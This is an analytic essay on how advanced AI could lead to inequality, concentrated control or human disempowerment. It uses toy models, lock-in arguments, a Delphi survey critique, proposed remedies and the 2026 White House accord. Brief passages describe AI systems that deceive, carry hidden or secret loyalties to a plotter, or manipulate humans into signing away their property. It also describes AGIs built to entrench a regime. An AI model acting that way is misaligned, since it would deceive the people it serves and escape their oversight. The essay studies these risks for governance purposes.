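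Defence may deserve more weight than it usually gets. The Andaman Islanders kept hunting and gathering for thousands of years because farmers had no ships that could reach them. In space, distance might give every settled region similar protection, and in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies completely. People who expect to be safe later also have a reason to compete as hard as anyone else now. In the earlier example, the group that grew by 2% could reinvest everything until all the resources had owners and then spend its wealth on what it valued. Selection would favour patient people, who can have almost any values. This strategy fails if attack stays easier than defence, or if centuries of postponing everything else change what people want.

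A world government is the most obvious solution, but Assadi warns that it could become a global tyranny. A world government would also have to last, because if it broke up after a million years, it would have ruled for only a small fraction of the time that the Earth will support life, and competition could shape the rest. He suggests that promoting coordination between independent actors may be a better aim.

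### Agreements instead of a ruler

The fish farmers could enforce the use of filters without a dictator. Each could deposit several thousand dollars with a trusted third party and lose the money if their filter were off. Once the expected penalty exceeded the $299 a month saved by cheating, everyone would run a filter in their own interest. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, cooperated without such deposits. In the 1970s they divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for starting places, moved along by one spot each day, and watched one another to prevent cheating.

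Agreements between powerful states are harder to keep. Assadi gives the example of two countries that agree the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving the first country 60% of what they are disputing. But those gains would make the first country stronger, and it might then demand the rest. The second country may prefer to fight now, while it still has a 40% chance of winning.

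Deposits could help here too, and researchers have proposed them for climate treaties. But no deposit is large enough if a country could take over the whole world by breaking the treaty, because it would then also control the bank that holds the money. Another proposal is for rivals to jointly build "treaty bots", robots that would enforce an agreement whatever their makers later wanted. Each side would have to be sure that the other hadn't hidden anything in the design. A 2015 programming contest shows how difficult that could be. Contestants had to write software for nuclear inspections that looked honest to expert reviewers but would cheat when used. The winning program changed how much data it compared, so an object with only a tiny amount of nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could have used it to claim credit for dismantling weapons that it still had.

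Assadi doubts that advanced AI systems will cooperate easily by showing one another their code, as some writers expect. Present systems are enormous neural networks, and reading the numbers inside one may reveal little about what it will do. Progress in interpreting them would help, but progress in deception would make cooperation harder, and he thinks it is too early to be confident about which will have the greater effect.

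Better commitments would also have a drawback, because a machine that can guarantee its owner will keep a promise can also guarantee the owner will carry out a threat. Holders would need to agree from the start that nobody may make such threats or give in to them. Destroyers would refuse to join this agreement, so the others would have to be willing to restrain them by force.

If all this worked, the result might count as one of Bostrom's singletons, but unlike in World 3, no individual could change the rules at will. Many actors could have the enforcement that people hope to get from a dominant actor and still make their own decisions about almost everything else. But they would have to write the rules narrowly, because even a treaty signed by ten thousand people, if it settled every large question in advance, would leave later generations with as little say as they would have under a dictator.

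Timing might be the greatest obstacle to an agreement, because an actor that expects to win outright has little reason to sign one. Suppose two states each believe they have a 60% chance of ending up in charge of everything. If both value resources linearly, each will demand at least 60% in return for giving up its chance, and there isn't enough to satisfy them both. If value is logarithmic, a state that settles for half of everything is only one doubling short of having it all. Agreement should therefore be easiest among actors who value extra resources much less once they have plenty, and before any of them has a clear lead.

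## Whether concentrated control is worse than continued inequality

If rivals can't reach an agreement, one of them may win outright, or many may keep very unequal shares for a long time. Most people would probably prefer the second outcome, but the simplest way of comparing the two gives no reason to prefer either.

### A case where concentration makes no difference

Suppose that a holder with good values turns their whole share of control into something valuable, while a holder with bad values produces nothing. Each holder's values are good with probability $p$, whatever the others are like. Let $s_i$ be the share of holder $i$, and let $g_i$ be 1 if that holder's values are good and 0 if they aren't. The value of the future is then

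$$V = \sum_i s_i g_i$$

1. On average $g_i$ equals $p$, so holder $i$ contributes $s_i p$.
2. The shares add up to one, so the expected value of the future is $p$, however people divide control.
3. The variance of $g_i$, a measure of how widely it spreads around its average, is $p(1-p)$. Because the holders are independent, we can multiply each variance by the square of that holder's share and add up the results:

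$$\text{Var}(V) = p(1-p)\sum_i s_i^2 = \frac{p(1-p)}{N_{\text{eff}}}$$

If $p$ is 0.3, a single ruler and ten equal holders both give an expected value of 0.3, but the variance is 0.21 with the single ruler and 0.021 with the ten. The single ruler has a 70% chance of producing no value, compared with 2.8% for the ten. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with value equal to the square root of the share in good hands, so the first few good galaxies add the most value.

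| Who holds control | Effective number of holders | Variance, linear value | Expected value, linear | Expected value, square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 1 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| One holder with half, 500 with 0.1% each | 4 | 0.053 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Ten equal holders | 10 | 0.021 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| A thousand equal holders | 1,000 | 0.00021 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

Someone who valued resources linearly and didn't mind risk would be indifferent between a 30% chance of a universe that is good everywhere and the certainty of one that is good in 30% of places. For such a person, concentrated control is worse only if some further claim is also true. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that neither concentrated nor widespread access to AI is automatically safe, and that anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentration has to explain how the influence becomes harmful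 and why nobody corrects it.

### Reasons to expect a difference

The people who end up in sole control may have worse values than everyone else. 80,000 Hours thinks it quite likely that people willing to seize power would have other bad traits, though it allows that a decent person might reluctantly take power to stop a dangerous race. Seth Herd, in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI*, expects near-perfect power and knowledge to make people better. The evidence on leaders and laboratory volunteers neither confirms this nor rules it out.

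Continued inequality has the same defect, in proportion to how much control the selected people hold. If the winner of a ruthless contest has a 0.2 chance of having good values and everyone else has a 0.3 chance, the expected share of control held by people with good values is 0.2 when the winner rules alone and 0.25 when the winner holds half of all control. Great wealth also has its own selection effect. If the world ends up belonging to whoever saves most and restricts their heirs, as Trammell and Patel expect, people who gave their money away will not be among the owners. This selection is probably milder than a coup's, but it could continue for centuries.

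Diminishing returns are a much better reason to object to concentration than to inequality. In the table, the square root does not raise the expected value under a single ruler, because the good share is always zero or one. The expected value is far higher with ten equal holders. It is also far higher in the very unequal world, where one holder has half of everything, because some of the other 500 almost certainly have good values and together control enough to matter. Most of this benefit remains until one holder has nearly everything. If the largest holder had 99% and many small holders divided the rest, the expected value would be about 0.34.

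The curve can also bend the other way. Suppose good values achieve nothing unless the people who hold them have more than half of all control, perhaps because they need a majority to ban a terrible weapon. With ten equal holders, good values would then succeed only 4.7% of the time, compared with 30% under the single ruler.

We can also infer little about bad things from diminishing returns to good ones. If 1% of possible holders of power are malicious, a single ruler brings a 1% chance of torment everywhere. A thousand equal holders would include about ten malicious ones, so some torment would be almost certain. The expected amount of torment is the same in both cases. Someone who thinks that no quantity of good could make up for even one permanent hell might prefer the single ruler's 99% chance of no torment, unless the other holders could intervene, while someone who most fears a universe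 with no refuge would choose the thousand.

Larger groups did better in Forethought's model of devoted holders, rivals and easygoers because of trade, even though value in the model was linear. If the easygoers couldn't sell their distant galaxies, ten thousand holders would achieve the same value as one, 0.0001. An unequal world keeps this advantage because a small fortune can buy unwanted galaxies, but only if people can make bargains and check that they are kept.

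Forethought gives an example in which trading partners can't check whether the other has kept a deal. Earl, on Earth, agrees to spend some of his resources on matter arranged to produce pleasure, and in return Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, agrees to run copies of Earl. From a distance, computers doing either job look about the same, and even an honest inspector's report would take 2.5 million years to travel between Andromeda and Earth. A divided universe might therefore lose much of its trade too, unless its owners let some common institution inspect them all.

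Finally, being ruled might be a wrong in itself, as Pettit's account of domination implies. That would count against World 3 however kind its ruler was. Whether it counts against continued inequality depends on who is subject to whom, which the effective number of holders doesn't measure. If ten rulers each owned a tenth of the universe and nobody could leave their ruler's territory, the effective number would be ten, but everybody else would still be subject to a ruler. People who can vote, or move to another owner's territory, are in a better position even if they own almost nothing.

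### Errors that nobody can undo

Permanence alone doesn't make concentrated control worse than continued inequality, because it would preserve a good dictator's decisions as well as a bad one's mistakes. If a new regime took over every century and each had a 0.3 chance of being good, good regimes would rule for 30% of the time over a very long period. If the first regime never ended, the expected share would also be 30%.

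Permanence does harm when people would otherwise get rid of bad regimes faster than good ones. Suppose a bad regime has a 2% chance of falling each year, a good one has a 1% chance, and each successor still has a 30% chance of being good. Good regimes would then hold power about 46% of the time. Locking in the first regime would reduce the expected share to 30%. It would do even more harm if people also learned from their mistakes, so that later regimes were better than earlier ones.

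#### How AI could preserve a regime

The standard discussion of this danger is "AGI and Lock-in" (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They argue that people will be able to store even very complicated values for an extremely long time without losing any information. They also argue that, with enough investment, people could build institutions out of AI systems that faithfully pursue those values until something outside stops them or the values themselves require them to stop. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, they argue, it could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

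Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) summarises how this would work for a dominant power that wanted to keep a constitution in force.

1. Engineers train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. The dominant power puts that AGI in charge, or builds all police and military robots to obey the constitution and to consult the AGI when its meaning is unclear.
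3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights in many places.
4. It regularly loads the original version to check that the working versions, which learn and change, still have the same goals.

Forethought compares the last step to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court. A rough calculation shows why the third step is so effective. If ten sites each have a 1% chance of losing their copy in a given year, and the surviving sites replace any lost copies, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is one in $10^{20}$. This assumes the losses are independent, but a war or a design flaw could affect every site at once. Copying also preserves any errors in the original.

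The other things that used to end regimes might also disappear. Forethought suggests that if Stalin had been able to upload his mind or train a close imitation of it before he died in 1953, every member of the Politburo, the police and the army could have been a copy of him. A later ruler might not need surveillance, because people able to design the next generation could make it approve of the regime. 80,000 Hours adds that opponents would have no valuable labour to withhold, and that a global regime would have no foreign enemies.

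All of this requires engineers to give an AGI the goals they intend, and to know that they have succeeded. The record so far gives no basis for predicting how an institution of this kind would fare over a million years. But the argument removes the usual reason for expecting tyrannies to end, which is that all previous ones depended on mortal people who could change sides.

#### Could owners lock in unequal property?

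Finnveden and his co-authors consider a feature of the world locked in once uncertainty about its long-run outcome has fallen a great deal. By this broad definition, a distribution of wealth could be locked in even while the owners of that wealth kept trading and building.

The thousand owners of World 2 could use the same technology to protect their property from one another and from everyone else. According to Forethought, two countries without a common ruler could make a treaty permanent if each could verify that every police and military AI on both sides would obey it. The owners could make a similar treaty, though they might not need one if defence became much easier than attack. An owner could also commit irrevocably to retaliate against any serious attack, even if retaliating did it great harm, which would make weaker owners harder to dispossess. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*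 raises the possibility of countries making such commitments.

*On Owning Galaxies* doubts that human property would survive in any such arrangement. An AI far cleverer than its human trading partners could get them to sign away everything in legally binding contracts. Many AI systems might respect one another's property, as countries respect international law, but humans wouldn't be parties to their agreements. This is a serious objection to relying on property rights, but it doesn't make inequality less durable than dictatorship, because AI systems that ignored human contracts would presumably ignore a dictator's constitution too.

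In one respect, unequal property could be harder to undo than concentrated control. A ruler can change their mind, but a treaty between a thousand owners might require all of them to agree to any change. If each owner had an independent 99% chance of accepting some reform, they would all accept it only about 0.004% of the time. Even at 99.9% each, the reform would pass only about 37% of the time.

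A property treaty normally settles less than a ruler's constitution would. It determines who owns what, but each owner can still give land away, free the people on it, or conclude that some neglected kind of being can suffer. A ruler who wrote every important rule into a constitution would leave nobody these choices.

But owners could fix their own values with the same tools. A religious zealot might alter their own mind so that no evidence could shake their faith, and people who never died would never make way for a generation with different views. Forethought suggests that moral progress may depend on new people growing up without too much pressure to share their elders' views, and that we could lose this even without a dictatorship. 80,000 Hours asks us to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians as permanent policy. A thousand Victorian landowners who had all fixed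 their descendants' values would have disagreed about a lot but shared many blind spots.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It started under interim agreements. Its members began negotiating permanent ones five years later, and those took effect four years after that. The interim terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

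Time limits on control would be easier to enforce in an unequal world than under a sole ruler. If each owner holds their galaxies for a fixed term, everyone else has a reason to enforce the deadline and some power to do so. A sole ruler could promise to step down after 19 years, but nobody could make them keep the promise unless AI systems enforced the constitution even against the ruler.

#### Inequality that doesn't last

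An unequal world that isn't locked in has the opposite problem. Suppose that each year there is a 0.1% chance that one actor defeats all the others and takes sole control. The chance that this happens within 1,000 years is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

In the first century the chance is under 10%, so several generations might reasonably think the arrangement is stable. Over 10,000 years it is above 99.99%. To keep the chance below 10% over a million years, people would have to hold the yearly risk to about one in ten million.

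The risk might not stay constant. If it started at 0.1% a year and halved every century, the chance of sole rule ever arising would be only about 18%. An unequal world could also settle into a secure democracy. If the chance of that were 0.2% a year and the chance of sole rule stayed at 0.1%, two thirds of such worlds would end as democracies. Even so, a small bias towards concentration matters a great deal when sole rule is easy to establish and almost impossible to end.

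Supporters of continued inequality therefore have to either make the shares permanent or leave them open to change. Making them permanent may also make permanent any mistake in the original division, while leaving them open carries some chance each year of concentrated control, the outcome these supporters most want to avoid.

### When a dominant actor would be better

Competition can also end in disaster for everyone. Let $c$ be the chance that it destroys everything, let $v$ be the value of the unequal world if it doesn't, and let $D$ be the expected value of a future under a dominant actor. The dominant actor is better when

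$$D > (1-c)\,v$$

If $c$ is 0.2 and $v$ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.4.

In the neutral case, $D$ and $v$ both equal $p$, so even a tiny risk from competition makes a dominant actor the better choice. Opponents of concentration therefore need reasons for expecting sole rule to be worse that are strong enough to outweigh that risk. The next table gives the break-even point under different assumptions, comparing one ruler with ten equal holders.

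| Assumption | One ruler is better if competition destroys everything with a chance above |
|---|---|
| Neutral case: everyone has a 0.3 chance of good values | 0% |
| The ruler has only a 0.2 chance | 33% |
| Value is the square root of the good share | 43% |
| Both of these | 62% |

The answer also depends heavily on how likely the worst rulers are. Suppose there is a 55% chance of a good ruler whose future is worth 0.8, a 40% chance of a neglectful one worth 0.1, and a 5% chance of a malicious one worth −1. The average is 0.43, just above the threshold of 0.4. If the chance of a malicious ruler were 10% and that of a good one 50%, the average would fall to 0.34 and the verdict would reverse, and nobody can estimate these probabilities to within five percentage points.

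The yearly risk that the unequal world collapses into sole rule lowers its value, which makes the dominant actor look better by comparison. If the unequal world has a 63% chance of ending up under one ruler, and nearly all of the future's value comes after that, the threshold drops from 0.4 to about 0.3. This assumes that a later ruler would be as good as one who took over now, but one who won after centuries of conflict could easily be worse.

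The comparison so far leaves out the dangers of getting to sole control. 80,000 Hours warns that the prospect of a single winner could make powerful actors more willing to take risks, since they would lose everything if they failed. If the struggle for dominance had a 10% chance of destroying the world, the future under the eventual winner would need to be worth at least 0.44 to justify the risk.

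The formula also compares only two options. Forethought thinks that plans for a single project or a single leading country carry a strong risk of autocracy, and prefers versions that divide power within the leading country or coalition. A country could split AI development among several companies, or the members of a coalition of democracies could check one another's power. Either arrangement might suppress the most destructive competition without letting one person's values determine everything. But it would be difficult to keep power divided once the outside rivals were gone.

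### The 80,000 Hours position

80,000 Hours ranks extreme concentration of power created by AI among the world's most pressing problems. It gives a fair amount of weight to the common-sense view that handing the future to a few people is wrong, and says its more specific arguments feel "more brittle".

Tyranny is the most obvious harm that 80,000 Hours describes. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, and 80,000 Hours argues that democracies usually prevent this by requiring broad support for what the government does. Vietnam, which was not a democracy and had its own reasons for invading, drove the regime from power in early 1979. Under a single world government, there would have been no other country to intervene.

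80,000 Hours thinks the future could be much less good than it might have been, even under a benevolent ruler. Most people would be politically powerless, fewer values and ways of life would survive, and those in charge might never question their own beliefs. It grants that a ruler who cared about learning what is right might reflect more than people otherwise would, but from a narrow range of experience.

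80,000 Hours accepts that concentrated power could reduce the dangers of racing, war and biological weapons, but argues that regulation, international agreements and better safety techniques could do the same without a dictatorship. Some precautions help with both problems. For example, an audit that looks for hidden goals in an AI model could catch goals planted by a human plotter as well as goals that arose by accident.

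80,000 Hours concludes that nobody yet knows whether concentrated power would make the other risks from AI better or worse overall. It thinks people might be able to make $c$ small without a dominant actor, and it expects $D$ to be low. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't estimate either number. Someone who thought an uncontrolled race had a 60% chance of killing everyone could therefore accept most of its arguments and still prefer a dominant actor. 80,000 Hours also calls the present concentration of wealth and power a problem in its own right, and several of the harms it lists would also occur in a world that belonged to a thousand families.

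### Dividing space among existing rulers

Today's powers could divide everything between them instead of fighting for it. The AI Futures Project's Plan A relies on roughly this kind of agreement. As *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains, the deal would start with the United States and China and later include every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain. There would be no global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would check that it did. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the computing power its rival had added since signing, for instance with kill switches.

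One objection is that an agreement like this could give dictators permanent power. China has about 17% of the world's people. If it received the same share of 20 billion reachable galaxies, whoever controlled its government could rule 3.4 billion of them. Plan A's epilogue gives claims to individuals, but a government with a loyal robot police force could decide what its citizens did with theirs. According to Nord and colleagues, 74% of people now live in autocracies. If the galaxies given to people were divided equally among them and every current regime then became permanent, autocrats would control about 74% of those galaxies.

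A secure division would also remove a pressure that has helped to end dictatorships. Foreign powers have defeated some, and others have reformed because they were falling behind. A regime with a guaranteed share and an automated army would have little to fear from military defeat or from falling behind. Forethought notes that a single country could use AI to make its regime permanent without dominating the world, if it could keep its share of global power.

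The alternative to dividing resources might be a race that the worst ruler could win. Forethought argues that a guaranteed 80% of the enormous wealth superintelligence would create is much better than an 80% chance of getting all of it and a 20% chance of getting nothing. That is true for someone who values additional resources less as they get more of them. Someone who values every additional unit equally would be indifferent.

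The same arithmetic applies to the people who would live under the dictators. If democracies had an 80% chance of winning everything in a race, an average of one fifth of the universe would end up under dictatorship, the same share as if the two sides divided it 80/20. Dividing it would guarantee that some people, but not everyone, lived under a permanent dictatorship.

Racing could also destroy both sides, which favours division as long as the divided universe would be good overall. Suppose a galaxy is worth 1 under democracy and −1 under dictatorship. If democracy gets 80% of the galaxies, the split is worth an average of 0.6 per galaxy. A race with a 20% chance of destroying everything, which democracy would otherwise win 80% of the time, is worth 0.48. Racing is better only if life under the dictators would be bad enough to outweigh everything good elsewhere. If each of their galaxies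 were worth −5, the split would be worth −0.2 and the race −0.16.

The objection is therefore strongest against a division that puts no limits on what a ruler may do at home. A treaty could ban slavery and torture everywhere, let anyone move to another country's territory and take their claim with them, and expire unless the parties renewed it. Rulers who mainly want wealth and safety might accept such terms, because a tiny fraction of their galaxies would satisfy them. Rulers who want power over people would lose much more from a right to leave, and the other parties would have to decide how much of the universe they would give up, or how great a risk of war they would accept, to secure that right.

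## How the description chosen changes what people try to prevent

People who agree about what AI will do can still want quite different laws, depending on whether they describe the danger as inequality, concentrated control or disempowerment. For example, a treaty that let people leave a dictator's territory would matter a great deal to someone worried about concentrated control, but would be no improvement to someone who only compared how many galaxies each person owned.

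### Three descriptions

| Description | Who loses | Who is responsible | What counts as success | Test worlds it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising inequality | People who own little | Governments, and perhaps employers | Smaller gaps, or nobody poor | 3 and 4 |
| Concentration of control | Everyone outside the ruling group | Whoever takes control | Nobody can decide alone | 4, and the poverty in 1 |
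| Disempowerment | Most or all people | Often nobody in particular | People can still change course | The poverty in 1, and on some definitions 3 |

Responsibility for inequality is the most disputed entry. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) quotes an expert who thinks that companies owe help to the call-centre workers they replace with chatbots, but that the chatbots' makers owe them nothing, just as nobody expects solar panel makers to look after coal miners.

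Many people who are powerful now would lose out under concentrated control. A billionaire or a minister could stay rich and still lose all influence to a rival, so 80,000 Hours thinks nearly everyone has an interest in preventing concentrated control. Billionaires are much more likely to support that than taxes on the rich.

Often no one is to blame for disempowerment, because each person who hands a task to AI may be acting sensibly, as in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Which worlds the term covers also depends on whose influence counts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent disempowerment as humanity losing meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, with no realistic way to regain it, even if people stay alive and prosperous. This definition, like Bales's definition of disenfranchisement, may leave out World 3, because a human rules that world.

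### How a survey merged two of them

Writers often switch between descriptions. The 80,000 Hours article on extreme power concentration opens with figures on poverty and private fortunes, and later describes the danger as the political disempowerment of almost everyone. Readers of an essay can usually work out which problem the writer means, but readers of a survey can't tell which problem a respondent had in mind, because each answer is just a number.

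Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 people completed the three rounds, held between September and November 2025. The experts considered 24 risks from a database maintained at MIT. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations would take no new precautions, and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

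One of the 24 risks was "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". Only the 80 experts who claimed relevant knowledge could rate its severity. Their mean rating was 3.47 out of 5, just below the top score of 3.49, which three risks shared. On average, they put the chance of a catastrophe at 18.0% without new precautions (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%) and 11% with them. When the whole panel chose their top three concerns, 23.5% included this one, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

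These numbers are high, but it is hard to tell what they measure, because an expert who expected a few companies to own most of the economy and one who expected a dictatorship would both have used this item. In the published comments, one expert imagined the three largest AI companies selling personal data to a government that used it for surveillance. Others wrote about the ten largest companies' share of the American stock market, the lack of AI resources in poorer countries, the effect of vast fortunes on house prices, and start-ups going out of business. Only the first comment is mainly about political control. The published comments are a selection, so they don't show how many experts had each concern.

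The word "catastrophic" adds to the difficulty because it covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "authoritarian lock-in". Another expert, commenting on a separate item about inequality and jobs, pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would meet the financial threshold if they were out of work for a year. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that permanent dictatorship might belong with far larger disasters. The 18% could therefore be mostly a forecast of large but temporary financial losses or mostly one of permanent dictatorship.

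The fall from 18% to 11% also does not show which precautions would help, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the precautions only briefly. They accept that experts may have pictured different policies. For example, one expert might have imagined higher taxes and another a ban on secretly loyal AI.

The survey also had separate items for inequality and for loss of human agency, so inequality appeared twice, while concentrated control appeared only in combination with it. World 3 didn't fit any item well, because the merged item's definition describes concentrated power that leads to greater inequality. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that broad categories may have hidden distinctions, and explain that finer ones would have asked too much of the experts. Splitting the merged item would have lengthened the list from 24 risks to 25.

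### Testing the remedies

A policy can raise people's incomes, give them more of a say, or make them less likely to lose the say they have. Much of the public discussion is about raising incomes.

#### Cash and capital

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, compares ways of sharing income once machines do most of the work. It ranks the main proposals by how much control citizens would gain over the capital that earns this income, setting aside how governments would raise the money.

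1. With cash payments, citizens influence companies only by electing politicians who tax and regulate them.
2. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares. It can vote as a shareholder and collect dividends even if a company moves abroad.
3. With universal basic capital, citizens own the shares and can vote themselves.
4. With kill switches as well, each citizen owns actual equipment and can redirect it, shut it down or destroy it.

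Someone who cares only about inequality has little reason to prefer shares to cash of the same value. Trammell and Ho give three reasons a government might still hand out capital instead of letting people buy it. People might save too little, the state might be able to arrange it more cheaply, and widely spread ownership might protect everyone from the political power of the very rich. The last reason makes sense only to someone worried about control.

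Cash would clearly help the poor in Worlds 1 and 2. It would do nothing in World 3, where everyone already receives a high and equal income from a ruler who could stop paying it. Trammell and Ho think the fear that governments would stop paying may be too fatalistic, since rich countries already support many old or disabled people. But pensioners vote, and most of them used to work, so the support they receive is weak evidence about a society in which nobody's work or vote matters.

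Equal shares would, on paper, raise the effective number of owners in World 2 from a thousand to eight billion. But each person's vote would almost never decide anything, and fund managers might cast most of the votes, as they could in Czechoslovakia. Trammell and Ho suggest that a democratically run sovereign fund could give citizens more control than scattered shares would, because it could vote on behalf of all of them at once. In World 3, the same fund would give the ruler control of every share.

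Of these proposals, only kill switches might give people a say in Worlds 3 and 4, because owners could use them without anyone's permission. If a third of citizens turned off their machines, about a third of production would stop, much as in a strike. But a ruler would presumably remove the switches, so people would need to have them before anyone took control. In World 4, people who relied on the machines for food might not dare to turn them off, and if they did, they still wouldn't know how to run things afterwards. Trammell and Ho say that fitting essential infrastructure with such devices would carry immense risks, and they offer the idea mainly to show how far control could go.

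#### Taxes on wealth

The effect of a wealth tax on control depends on what people do with the proceeds. In World 2, the government could tax the thousand owners 2% of their wealth each year and divide the money equally among everyone. If people spend it, they live better, but the thousand still own practically everything. If people invest it and all assets earn the same return, the thousand's share falls to half after about 34 years and to 13% after a century. The effective number of owners rises to about 4,000 at the first point and about 57,000 at the second.

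A tax can therefore spread ownership, but slowly, and the owners would have decades to lobby against it or invest abroad. It would achieve nothing in World 3, because the ruler's power comes from command of the state, not private wealth.

#### Audits, rival projects and access

Audits for hidden loyalties could stop a plotter from making votes worthless, though they don't raise anyone's income or give anyone a vote. They would find nothing in World 3, where the systems openly obey the ruler, or in World 4, where the systems obey nobody. Even today, an army could openly train its AI to obey the head of state instead of the law, and an audit for hidden loyalties would miss the danger.

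Having several independent AI projects instead of a single Western one makes it harder for any one project to overrule everybody else. But if five people ran five projects, only those five would gain much influence. Rivalry between the projects could also bring World 4 closer if each handed more decisions to AI to keep up with the others.

Wider access to strong models might help with both income and influence. Someone with a capable model could start a business, or challenge an official decision without paying a lawyer. 80,000 Hours wants companies to share their best systems widely when that is safe, and otherwise with bodies such as Congress and outside auditors. It also suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States, since a model is little use without computers to run it. But a company that provides access can withdraw it or bias the model's advice. Access also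 wouldn't restore the wages of people whose work AI does more cheaply.

| Remedy | Income in Worlds 1 and 2 | A say in Worlds 1 and 2 | Effect in Worlds 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payments | Restores it | None | None |
| Equal voting shares | Restores it | Restores some, if owners can organise | None, unless a ruler respects the votes |
| Taxes on wealth | Restores it, if the government pays out the money | Restores some, if people invest the money | None |
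| Audits for hidden loyalties | None | Protects what people still have | None |
| Several AI projects | Little | Protects what people still have | None, though rivalry could lead to World 4 |
| Wider access to models | Some, for people who can use them | Restores some | Little, since others control the access |

Almost nothing on this list works once World 3 or World 4 exists, so while people still have influence, governments would have to adopt the measures that protect it.

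### Does the wording itself do harm?

Some writers think the terms people use could make these outcomes more likely. The LessWrong critic of the "AI 2040" epilogue worries about talk of a "permanent underclass". If people believe they will keep forever whatever they own when AI overtakes them, they have a reason to grab as much as possible first. They might take reckless risks or oppose safety rules that would delay their gains. The critic's only evidence is that memes about escaping the permanent underclass are already circulating, which shows that the phrase is popular but not that it has changed anyone's behavior. A gentler name also wouldn't remove the incentive, because it comes from the belief that ownership will be permanent.

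80,000 Hours recommends less adversarial language and calls "power grabs" a "spicier" term than "power concentration", but cites no evidence that it provokes more opposition. Wording can affect political opinions. Tom Smith's "That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter" (1987) reported that Americans' support for more spending was around 40 percentage points higher when surveys asked about "assistance to the poor" instead of "welfare". Nobody seems to have run a similar test on terms for AI and power. A power grab is deliberate, but power can become concentrated without anyone intending it. Always using "power concentration" might therefore offend fewer people but would make deliberate plots harder to discuss.

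A third worry is that warnings could give power-seekers ideas or start a scramble for control. Consider a leader for whom waiting is worth 1 if their rivals also wait and 0 if a rival seizes control first, while trying to seize control is worth 0.6 either way. The leader will try if they think the chance of a rival trying is above 40%. A warning that raised their estimate from 30% to 50% would therefore lead them to try, even though nobody had become more ambitious.

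A warning about seizing power with AI could give someone the idea, but 80,000 Hours gives no example of this happening, and the people best placed to do it have probably thought of it already. 80,000 Hours advises favoring work that plotters can't easily use, such as audits and transparency rules, over detailed accounts of how to take over. This advice seems sensible even on weak evidence, because following it has few downsides.

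### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. The accord commits each company to four layers of control. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces most of the text.

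1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks the same thing from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees repairs.

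The companies promise nothing about inequality, including wages, taxes and who owns the machines. They also don't promise to limit how many decisions people hand over to AI, so a company could automate half of a government and still keep its promises.

The accord bears more on concentrated control, but only indirectly. Monitoring a model's alignment could uncover a secret loyalty, although the accord doesn't list that among the dangers. The outside auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company presumably decides what is intended, so a model openly built to serve the company's chief executive might pass. The board committee could restrain an executive, but it would probably be less able to do so at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

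The accord also lacks a common testing method and a common auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the companies' freedom to choose their own auditors. It suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that broke its public promises, but complains that the accord doesn't settle when the government may intervene or what tools it may use. That gap also matters for concentrated control because, as 80,000 Hours warns, stronger government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

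The signatories could therefore keep every promise while the world became World 2, or World 3 if the ruler were a head of state. The accord deals with accidents and misuse, so this isn't necessarily a fault in it, but it would be a mistake to count the accord as protection against rule by a few.

An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days. Both names describe what machines can do and leave out who controls them.

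A separate declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security, has similar aims. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, six countries and ten AI companies have backed it, but the United States and China have not. The companies agree to some independent testing, early warnings and shutting down systems that go wrong. The signatories also declare that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. This is an argument against relying on one dominant actor, but it doesn't oblige the signatories to share control.
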